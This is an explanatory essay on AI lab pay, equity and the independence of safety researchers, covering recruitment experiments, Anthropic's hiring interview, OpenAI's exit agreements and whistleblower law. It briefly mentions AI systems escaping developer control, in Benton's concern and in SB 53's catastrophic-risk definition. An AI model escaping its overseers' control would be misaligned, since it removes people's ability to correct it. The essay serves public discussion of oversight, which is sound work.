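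Bengio has interests of his own. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. When he wrote his essay, Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, and the essay was partly an appeal for recruits. He pointed out that LawZero has no shareholders, but his reputation now depends partly on whether its approach works.

Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. His reasons concerned oversight rather than pay. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan (2026), in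 *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew, though he did not say how many, thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was trying to show that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its competitors would compete on safety too.

Someone who leaves a lab for an outside evaluator may still have a financial stake in it, because they may own vested shares that the lock-up prevents them from selling. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, instead gave up his equity to leave, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026).

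### Who would fill the empty jobs

Benton described a dilemma that many safety researchers at AI companies feel. They may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Halberstadt (2026) argued in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that they should continue. He was opposing the same advice, though he did not mention Bengio.

The background was a dispute about prosaic alignment, which means making current kinds of models behave well with methods much like today's. Its critics say that these methods will probably fail on superintelligence and that labs need them to release products, so the research speeds the labs up without making anyone safer. They also say it may prevent a frightening but limited accident that could persuade people to pause. Halberstadt thought this was a good reason for independent researchers to choose their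 topics carefully, but not for anyone to refuse a job at a lab. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if a cautious candidate turns a job down, someone equally good who doesn't care about the risk of extinction will take it.

He also believed that insiders have more influence, and that resigning in protest, especially together with colleagues, attracts far more attention than never having joined. He advised new employees to announce what would make them quit, so that their friends could hold them to it. In a footnote he admitted that the same arguments seem to justify work on making models more powerful, which he opposed, and that he had no clear-cut answer to this.

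One commenter said that these arguments made a boycott more attractive, because if an equally good researcher will fill the post, a cautious person can do something else without weakening the lab's safety team. The commenter did not believe that replacements were so easy to find, having met people on these teams who were unreliable or very unproductive at times. But METR and Encode, an advocacy group, were also short of talent, and probably only people worried about catastrophe would fill their vacancies. The commenter thought that both groups did more per person to reduce the risk than most labs' alignment teams, and that most members of the labs' teams did not speak up loudly anyway.

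Halberstadt answered that an equally talented replacement could choose different work, such as preparing the current model for release instead of studying problems that will matter for more advanced ones. He agreed that anyone with a more useful safety job outside the labs should keep it, and said he was writing for people like himself, whose alternative was ordinary software engineering. He and Bengio therefore disagreed less than they first appeared to. Bengio's advice is most persuasive for people who could go to METR or LawZero, and Halberstadt's for people who would otherwise leave the field.

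Neither of them produced hiring data, so the quality of the likely replacement is a guess. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, gave a different reason to doubt that the next cautious person should join a lab. He thought a healthy movement needs some people to build trust with the labs and others to put public pressure on them, but that incentives draw too many towards the labs. If so, one more insider adds less than one more outside critic, even if insiders as a group are very useful.

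Halberstadt's argument supports taking the job but not accepting shares, because a cautious researcher could keep the post from going to someone less careful and still ask to be paid in cash.

### Declining to invest

One LessWrong commenter turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and safety views and to avoid taking part in something they believed increased the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted to avoid becoming biased in Anthropic's favour, in thought and speech.

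Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, accepted that this was a fair criticism of his policy, which was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He too had worried about signalling approval, and had discussed it with Yudkowsky before investing. He gave three reasons for going ahead: well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money elsewhere, he can give away more when he is richer, and his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well.

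This last reason amounts to holding the shares as insurance, which pays out only if Tallinn can sell them in time. He agreed that his policy does not work well if advanced AI arrives very soon, because he could not easily sell his stake in a private company. Anthropic's listing has since made its shares much easier to sell, at least for holders whose lock-up has ended.

Another commenter pointed out that investors may later find it socially harder to criticise a company they have backed, and suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns before investing. That would give engineers considering a job there a list of things to watch for. Tallinn did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined to invest. He believed Anthropic would have raised a similar amount elsewhere, and that its founders had wanted sympathetic investors to limit the influence of venture capitalists'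 desire for profit on the company's early strategy.

An investor who does not advise the lab or assess its models has fewer chances than a safety employee to act on a bias. The commenter's concern about speech still applies to someone like Tallinn, whose opinion of Anthropic influences other donors.

### What refusing shares leaves in place

An assessor paid only in cash can still be afraid of losing the job. If a researcher earning $1 million a year at a lab, entirely in cash, lost the job for being honest and took a nonprofit post at $178,000, the researcher would lose $822,000 a year. In less than three years, the total would exceed the $2.2 million that the early employee loses in the example above.

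A salary gives safety assessors a reason to please whoever can dismiss them, while shares give them a reason to want the company to prosper. Refusing shares removes only the second reason, so it helps most at labs whose managers already protect people who raise concerns. At such a lab, an assessor paid only in cash can report bad news with little personal risk, but one who holds shares still loses money if the price falls. Refusing shares helps much less where leaders punish bad news, because the assessor can still be dismissed.

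Shares in other companies create a similar conflict. Carlsmith already owned stock in several public companies whose fortunes depend on AI, and the reader who challenged him thought that people who influence a lab's risk assessments should ideally sell such holdings too. The reader acknowledged that this is difficult because AI now affects so much of the stock market, and thought it less urgent because employees have far more influence over the value of their own company. A one-month delay at Anthropic might lower its share price and raise those of its competitors, but a worldwide halt would lower nearly all of them. If a halt halved the share price of every AI company, someone with $500,000 in AI stocks would lose $250,000, even if they owned no shares in their employer.

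Voluntary refusal would also leave nearly all the shares with colleagues who worry less about conflicts of interest, because those who worry most are the most likely to turn shares down. This would affect who has money to give away, though it would hardly affect votes at Anthropic, where the founders and the trust have most of the control. As Carlsmith feared, it could also make safety work less attractive than other jobs at the lab to strong researchers who also care about pay. If the assessors who kept their shares were also less careful about the conflict, the worst-affected judgements would not improve. A lab could avoid this by attaching the restriction to the job, so that anyone who approves a model's release has no shares in the company.

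## Does higher pay change who enters the field?

People who favour market salaries expect higher pay to attract able candidates who would otherwise stay away, while people who favour modest salaries expect it to attract candidates who care less about the work. Both could be right. There seems to be no experiment on this in AI safety, but economists have run several on public service jobs in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia, where employers also worried about attracting less committed candidates. They varied the job advertisements at random from place to place, so any difference between the groups of applicants came from either the advertisements or chance.

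### Where better terms brought better applicants

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 people to find out which public services were lacking in 167 of its poorest and most violent municipalities and work with the authorities to improve them. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) compares what happened when the government advertised the same job at 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 recruitment sites and at 3,750 pesos at another 41. Applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos in their last job, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The lower offer was therefore a pay cut for the average applicant, and the higher one was a raise.

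The higher salary attracted 26% more applications. All 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. Those at the better-paying sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation, which the exam measured with questions about compassion, social justice and interest in policymaking.

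These differences are small. If someone picked one applicant at random from each group, the one from the better-paying site would have the higher motivation score about 53% of the time. But critics of high pay would have predicted less than 50%. The higher salary also made people more likely to accept a job offer, with 58% saying yes compared with 43% at the lower salary.

Applicants answered the motivation questions while trying to get the job, and those who stood to earn more had more reason to give flattering answers. Dal Bó and colleagues also did not measure how well the new staff did their jobs.

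In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) followed recruits into the job. In 2010 the Zambian government created a post for health workers who would visit households in remote villages. Charities had mostly left this work to informal workers, many of them volunteers. Recruitment posters in half of 48 districts stressed the chance to rise to a job such as nurse or clinical officer, while those in the other half stressed serving the community. Neither poster mentioned pay, which the government had not yet set, so the experiment tested career prospects, not salaries.

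| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score, average applicant | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Exam score, people chosen | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Community-mindedness, average applicant | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Community-mindedness, people chosen | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results who seemed somewhat less devoted to their community. The difference in devotion is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time if the posters had no effect. The devotion score also depends partly on whether applicants expected to be living in the same community in five to ten years, so someone who hoped to train as a nurse and move away would score lower even if they cared just as much about their neighbours.

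The gap disappeared among the people chosen. Local panels gave most weight to exam results, and the applicants with the best results were about equally community-minded whichever poster they had responded to. Ashraf and colleagues explain this by what applicants could earn elsewhere. Able people usually have better-paid options, so those who apply to be village health workers probably want to help. Less able people have fewer options and may apply for the career alone, but the panels rarely chose them.

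All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same things about their career prospects, so any later difference would reflect who they were rather than what they expected to gain. Over the next 18 months, those who had answered the career poster made 29% more household visits, or about 94 more each. In the areas they served, the share of children under five who were underweight was 25% lower. The career-poster recruits were no more likely to leave than the others. By 2019, only five of the 307 health workers from both groups had applied for the further training that promotion required.

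Exam scores and the other traits the researchers measured explained less than half of the difference in visits. The career poster apparently attracted people who were better at the job in ways nobody had measured. An employer cannot make up for a weak pool of applicants just by testing more carefully, because some of what matters will not show up in the tests.

### Where higher pay kept volunteers away

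The best evidence that money can put off committed people comes from Uganda, where BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting village women to give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC paid them no salary, but they earned a margin on goods such as soap, salt and cooking oil that they sold to their neighbours. Some earned almost nothing and a few a good deal, so BRAC could truthfully describe the earnings in very different ways.

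In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what 4,863 potential applicants in 315 villages expected to earn as health promoters. In some villages, a leaflet said that promoters earned up to 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $59). In others, it gave the average of 30,000 shillings or the minimum of 7,000. The actual terms were the same everywhere.

Higher advertised earnings attracted 36% more applicants, but also changed who applied. Deserranno (2015) reported in *Essays in Development Economics*, an earlier and fuller account, that women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply if they saw the highest earnings figure instead of the lowest, while women who had volunteered were 36% less likely to. BRAC preferred candidates who cared about helping the community, but it could appoint only those who applied. Deserranno later invited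 the new recruits to make a private donation to a public health charity, and those who had seen the highest figure gave 55% less than those who had seen the lowest.

About 27% of the 301 recruits quit within two years. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, the quit rate was 14 percentage points (72%) higher in villages where the highest earnings were advertised than in those where the lowest were. This implies that about 33% and 19% quit, respectively.

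Some of the women who quit may have been disappointed, since the highest figure was nearly seven times what promoters earned on average. When Deserranno adjusted for how socially motivated the recruits were, the effect on quitting shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. So the kind of person recruited seems to explain a good part of the effect, and disappointment could explain much of the rest. Socially motivated recruits also visited more households and carried out more check-ups, so BRAC did not get better work to make up for the lower commitment.

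To find out why the prospect of earning more might put off women who had worked for nothing, Deserranno had women in 231 other villages read one of the leaflets and then asked what they thought of the job. About 40% of those who saw the lowest earnings figure thought people did it mainly to make money, compared with 47% of those who saw the highest. Women who saw the highest figure also expected promoters to spend more of their time selling, but they did not expect harder work or longer hours. BRAC now stresses that the role is voluntary and says less about the earnings.

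### Why the results differ

Deserranno thinks the main difference is how much applicants already knew about the job. The Mexican and Zambian jobs were salaried government posts with a single kind of task, and everyone knew the employer. BRAC was new to the Ugandan villages, and its job combined health care with selling, so applicants used the pay to guess which part mattered more. Her explanation fits what the women told her, but it cannot explain every case. In a Danish study she cites, higher pay for public jobs would have attracted less honest and less public-spirited candidates, although Danes presumably know what public employment involves.

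The effect also depends on whether abler people tend to be more committed. In the model that Dal Bó and colleagues use, a person wants the job if *w* + *π* ≥ *v*, where *w* is the salary, *π* is the value they place on public service, and *v* is what they could earn elsewhere, which rises with ability. If commitment and ability are unrelated, a higher salary lowers average commitment, because at every level of ability it attracts people who care less about public service than those who would have applied before.

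Now suppose that outside earnings rise with commitment and are always exactly twice as large, so that *v* = 2*π*. The condition becomes *π* ≤ *w*. At a salary of 3, only people with a commitment of 3 or less apply, because anyone more committed can earn too much elsewhere. Raising the salary to 4 brings in people who are both more skilled and more committed than any earlier applicant. The software engineers who in 2021 were donating part of their high salaries instead of working for a safety nonprofit might be an example. If most of the people nonprofits fail to attract are like these engineers, higher pay would improve both skill and commitment, but nobody has measured whether they are.

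The employers also had different numbers of applicants to choose from. The Mexican government had more than six for each job, and the Zambian panels interviewed nearly five. BRAC had two or three, so any change in who applied would affect its hiring more. The Ugandan women who answered the different leaflets had similar levels of education, perhaps because education varied little in those villages. If few skilled people lived there, higher pay could hardly attract more of them. Skill varies far more among people who might work on AI safety, so the gains in Mexico and Zambia are more relevant to that field.

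### From village health workers to AI researchers

Raising a salary at a safety nonprofit from $120,000 to $160,000 would be about the same proportional change as the Mexican government made. The difference between the usual $178,000 for senior nonprofit staff and the $1 million a mid-level lab researcher earns is far larger than the pay differences these experiments tested.

The reassuring result in Zambia also depends on the job paying able people less than they could earn elsewhere. An engineer who turns down $400,000 to work at a nonprofit for $178,000 must have some reason other than money. An equally good engineer needs no other reason to join a lab that pays as well as any other employer, so the best applicants there may be no more committed than the rest. The experiments therefore give nonprofits some reason to think they can raise salaries without attracting the wrong people, as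 long as the salaries stay below what able applicants could earn in industry. The experiments don't support the same conclusion for a lab that pays the highest salaries in the market.

Like the BRAC job, a safety job at a lab combines work that may protect the public with work that helps to sell a product, and a very large offer could lead a committed candidate to think that the commercial work matters more. But AI researchers can read a lab's papers and talk to its staff, while the Ugandan women had little information beyond a leaflet. The effect is therefore more likely at a new organisation that few candidates know, including a nonprofit that tries to build its reputation by paying unusually well.

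Hiring mistakes would also be harder to notice in AI safety. The Zambian researchers could count household visits and weigh children, so they would have known within 18 months if the career poster had attracted people who did not care about the villagers. A safety organisation might wait years to learn whether a line of research was useful. The Zambian findings therefore apply better to jobs with visible results, such as building software for experiments, than to choosing what a field should study.

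A more relevant study, published by the economist Scott Stern in 2004, covered postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers at the same time. Employers that gave them more room to take part in science offered lower pay, even when he left out university jobs. The pattern appeared only when he compared offers to the same person. Suppose a strong biologist can choose between $100,000 with the freedom to publish and $110,000 without it, while a weaker one has a single offer of $80,000 without it. Across all three offers, freedom seems to go with higher pay ($100,000 against an average of $95,000), because the stronger candidate gets more of both. Comparing only the strong biologist's two offers shows that the job with the freedom to publish pays $10,000 less.

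A nonprofit that lets its researchers choose their questions and publish freely may therefore be able to pay less than a lab and still hire equally good people. At Anthropic, for example, Carlsmith needs approval to publish about his work there. But someone might take a pay cut to study whatever interests them most, rather than to prevent a catastrophe, so a low salary combined with a lot of freedom could select for curiosity as much as for concern about AI. An average also doesn't show how much people vary, which is one reason later researchers asked individual scientists how much extra pay they would want in exchange for giving up publishing.

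### Anthropic's interview question

In August 2026, Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, according to a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic puts all candidates through a "culture interview" with an employee picked for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero as a result.

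Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that the company suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them, which could explain the difference. It is also unclear when interviewers began asking the question. Two former employees said it was not part of the interview in the past, while posts on Blind, a site where employees discuss their companies anonymously, suggest that applicants were hearing it in 2025. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the culture interview is as old as the company. These accounts are consistent with the company adding the question later, perhaps as its shares became more valuable.

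The interview question about shares becoming worthless would be more useful if the right answer were harder to guess. One applicant wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if that happened, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer did not seem to like this answer. Applicants who have read the post or the later press coverage know to avoid it.

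The applicant's answer was also compatible with caring about safety, since a person can be miserable about losing a fortune and still vote to give it up. Interviewers who ask about feelings may reject some candid people of this kind and pass others who are better at saying what the interviewers want to hear.

Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants are committed, meaning they would really support such a decision, and that 90% of them pass. If 40% of the others also pass, 45 committed and 20 uncommitted applicants get through, so 69% of those who pass are committed. If the uncommitted applicants then learn what to say and 80% of them pass, the share falls to 53%, barely above the 50% the company would get without asking.

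Candidates have a financial reason to prepare for interviews. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, found that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, before any shares, and that some candidates were spending more than $4,000 on private coaching. The founder of one coaching company said that a few thousand dollars could lead to a salary $200,000 higher. With a raise of that size, $4,000 of coaching would pay for itself within a year, on average, if it increased a candidate's chance of getting the job by two percentage points. The reports describe coaching and mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies, but do not mention whether anyone rehearses the question about the shares.

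Anthropic also does not negotiate its offers, according to Mills's source. A fixed offer prevents people who bargain hard from earning more than colleagues who do the same job. But the company also never learns who would have accepted less, which might have been better evidence of a candidate's motives than an answer in an interview.

Past behaviour would be harder to fake. In Uganda, women who had volunteered in health care before they knew the job existed were 13 percentage points less likely to quit. Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they handled a moral dilemma, although candidates can prepare a good story about that too. An employer can check whether an applicant has taken a large pay cut to work on safety or turned down a job over safety concerns. But requiring such a record would exclude many younger people who have not had the chance to build one.

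Amodei has offered more encouraging evidence about motives. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) describes an essay in which he wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. His account may well be true of many of them, particularly those who joined when the company was small. But people who have just accepted a job have good reason to tell the chief executive that they admire his company's principles, and they did not have to give up much money to act on them.

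### Crowded fellowships and scarce senior staff

Many researchers enter the field through a fellowship rather than a job at a lab. Fellows train for a few months and work with a mentor. In April 2026 a participant in one fellowship collected what organisations had published about hiring over the previous three years. The participant found that many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 people were likely to complete a fellowship in 2026.

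An acceptance rate of 3% means about 33 applications for each place, though someone who applies to ten programmes counts ten times. Even so, programmes for beginners clearly do not need to pay more to get enough applications. The figures do not measure applicants' motives. Some may want to prevent a catastrophe, while others may see a fellowship as the first step towards a lab job worth $1 million a year. A rise in lab pay could therefore change who applies to a fellowship even if its stipend stayed the same.

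What participants do after a training programme is a better guide to their motives. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. This suggests that most of them were serious about safety, but pay in the field also rose considerably over those years, so staying did not always require a sacrifice. MATS is also prestigious, and other programmes may place a smaller share of their participants.

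Large numbers of applications can make selection worse. A Zambian panel interviewed roughly nine or ten people for two posts, while the most popular fellowships receive thousands of applications each round, and their staff have little time for each one. If higher pay attracted many more applicants with mixed motives, staff would struggle to tell those motives apart. Several fellowships already leave places empty because they cannot find enough people they want, though they may be rejecting good candidates by accident.

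Shortages are worst among experienced people. The posts and interviews that the participant drew on suggest that it is hard to find senior researchers who can supervise others, or experienced managers who understand the field. Organisations filling senior operations jobs seem mostly to have had to choose between committed beginners and experienced people who did not share their aims. Openings for generalists often attracted hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable.

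Low pay may be one cause of these shortages, and the newness of the field may be another. Higher pay would attract more of the experienced managers who do not share the field's aims, which might work well when hiring a finance director but badly when hiring someone to decide which research to fund. Pay may already influence which work people choose within the field. Most students who run university AI safety groups hope to become researchers, although the field is short of people to organise and manage its work. The participant thought this was partly because technical jobs pay better and partly because most of these students were already studying computer science.

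### Data that would settle the question

A nonprofit that raises its salaries could use records it already has to compare applicants from the year before and the year after. It could look at what they had earned, whether they had worked or volunteered on safety before, how reviewers rated them without knowing which year they applied, and what they were working on three years later. The comparison should include people who turned down an offer, since they show whom the nonprofit was losing at the old salary. But AI safety is changing so fast that applicants in consecutive years would differ even if pay had stayed the same. An organisation that raised pay for some jobs or cities a year before others could better separate the effect of pay from the effect of changes in the field.

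Anthropic has the steepest pay rise to study. Its shares increased in value many times over between 2021 and 2026, and the company could check whether later recruits had less experience of safety work, left sooner, or gave less to charity. The results would be hard to interpret because, over the same period, the company also became famous, hired many more salespeople, and made its donation match less generous for new recruits. If later employees gave less, a simple comparison with early employees would not show whether the cause was their motives or the terms they were offered.

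A large fellowship could run a proper experiment without varying pay. It could send some potential applicants an advertisement that stresses the stipend and the careers of former participants, and others one that stresses the risks the work might reduce. Both advertisements could be accurate, as BRAC's leaflets were. The fellowship could then give applicants a small payment and invite them to donate part of it to charity in private, after telling them that their choice would not affect their application.

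The fellowship would need about 3,900 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in motivation in Mexico. The most popular programmes might get that many in a round or two. Learning whether the advertisement affected people's later work would be much harder. If the programme accepted 3% of those applicants, it would have only about 117 people to follow, and could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation, more than five times the difference in Mexico. Several programmes would have to run the same experiment, wait a few years to see what their participants chose to do, and combine their results.

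## Do salaries and shares keep people silent?

A lab employee who is worried about safety might stay quiet because of a contract, because of their shares, or because they want to keep their job and their colleagues' good opinion. Higher pay could strengthen all three pressures. The first two can leave evidence, since someone can leak a contract and the dates on which people resign may show that they fear losing shares. The wish to stay employed and liked is much harder to detect, because people rarely say that they softened an opinion to please a manager.

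### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (quoted in Willison, 2024) that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

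A non-disparagement agreement is a contract that forbids someone to criticise a company. Employers usually offer departing employees extra money to sign one. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay that they had already earned. Someone with $2 million in vested shares was under as much pressure to sign as if OpenAI had offered them $2 million, but the threat cost OpenAI nothing.

A few days later, Piper published a second article based on leaked documents. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, which quotes both articles, some people had only seven days to decide whether to sign, and most gave in. Piper also reported that OpenAI had warned people who did not sign that it would exclude them from future tender offers, which would have left them with no practical way to sell their shares.

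Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance, refused to sign. TIME put the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value but thought it was probably at least 85% of his family's wealth. If both figures are right, the family would have had at most about $350,000 left. He was willing to lose the equity to stay free to speak about OpenAI, although he did not yet know what he wanted to say and the thought of media attention scared him a little.

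Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's first article. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported that the leaked documents showed Altman and other executives had signed papers giving the company the power to take back vested equity. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused him of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov made the accusation in a court declaration supporting a brief that twelve former employees filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025).

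On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, but the threat of losing it had persuaded others to sign. OpenAI also released most former employees from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported one exception, for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

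Outsiders still could not tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong a week later, estimated that hundreds of former employees had been under the ban, and noted that few had publicly confirmed their release. It invited anyone who was free to speak to say so, since those still under the agreement might not be allowed to mention it. One commenter was surprised that people who had moved into policy or model evaluation were silent, arguing that a promise not to criticise OpenAI should disqualify someone from most such jobs. Another replied that they had not heard of anyone OpenAI had failed to release. Some former employees may not have noticed the clause when they signed.

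### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and a culture in which staff could criticise the company openly. They asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who publicly shares confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

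Seven people signed the letter by name and six anonymously. Of the five who still worked at a lab they were criticising, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous, although OpenAI had promised less than two weeks earlier not to cancel anyone's vested equity. They may have distrusted the promise or been more afraid of losing their jobs. Some of the signers feared various kinds of retaliation, according to the letter.

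Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the accusations were surprisingly thin. In the *New York Times* article accompanying the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signers may have had little else to reveal, or they may still have been under confidentiality agreements. Those agreements forbid disclosing facts, whereas non-disparagement agreements forbid expressing unfavourable opinions. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless but might not be free to describe the test results that had convinced them.

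Kokotajlo accepted confidentiality terms when he joined OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements are common at technology companies and protect legitimate secrets, including details that could help someone misuse a model. Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic is milder, since it requires approval only for what he publishes about his work there.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, publicly questioned the company about them in the summer of 2024. Co-founder Sam McCandlish then acknowledged that Anthropic had routinely put such terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, and that it would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

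Habryka then asked whether Anthropic had also required some people to keep these agreements secret. In *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish answered that the company was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement, and that everyone was now free to say whether they had signed one.

According to McCandlish, Anthropic never tied these agreements to vested equity. Someone who refused to sign would presumably have lost only their severance pay. If that was three months' pay on a salary of $400,000, they would have lost $100,000, a twentieth of what Kokotajlo expected to lose. That is still a lot for someone who has just lost a job, and one commenter complained that McCandlish had not addressed the financial pressure to sign.

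Anthropic said it would keep honouring agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. OpenAI had made the same exception, and commenters guessed that its mutual agreements mainly covered the people who left to found Anthropic. If Dario Amodei signed one, it no longer restrains him much, since in March 2026 he called Altman's public statements about a military contract "straight up lies" (Fortune, 2026).

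### What whistleblower law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. It became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to Mondaq, developers also may not adopt or enforce a contract that prevents such reports. An exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a protected employee from going to the state attorney general, although it might still stop them from criticising the company in a newspaper.

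LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. Any employee can safely report that a developer has broken the law, for instance by publishing a seriously misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risks. If the danger does not involve breaking the law, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but that courts may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to the bill for narrowing the group of protected employees. Contractors have no protection, though labs often hire them to test models.

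The danger also has to be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model escaping its developer's control, but not a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however destructive. An employee may find it very hard to judge whether a danger nobody has seen before would reach the threshold.

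SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and report to the board every quarter. The law does not protect posts on social media or conversations with journalists, which the best-known critics of the labs have used to speak out.

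California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A $10,000 fine will not deter a frontier lab. The employee can also sue for damages, which is a more serious threat. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the employer has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

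New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's SB 53. New York's general whistleblower law was already broader than SB 53 in that it protects people who warn of serious harm to even one person.

Congress has considered stronger protection for whistleblowers but had not passed any by the summer of 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken and the danger falls well short of California's threshold. Grassley's office says restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from going to the federal government, and that 22 groups have written to the responsible committee in support of the bill.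 LegisLetter's *S. 1792* recorded in June 2026 that the committee had not acted on the bill for more than a year.

That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The amendment would also protect contractors, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft bill, also has whistleblower provisions. Congress was considering three other frontier AI bills by early December. None of the three would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

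Under Grassley's bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice the pay they had missed. Back pay may be small compared with lost shares. For example, if a lab dismissed a researcher with a $400,000 salary and $5 million in unvested shares, double back pay on the salary alone would be $800,000 after a year. Reinstatement would be worth much more if the shares then continued to vest, but the researcher would have to return to an employer they had just fought in court.

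### Shares that have not vested

Jacob Coxon's resignation is the best-known case of someone giving up unvested shares to criticise a lab. He had researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

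Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its shares begin to vest after six. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in overseeing its models.

The size of his grant is not public. On an ordinary four-year schedule, he would have earned an eighth of it after six months. If the whole grant was worth $4 million, he would have earned $500,000 by working two more months, but he would have had to stay another three and a half years for the rest. His first shares would have vested around November, the month Anthropic was listed.

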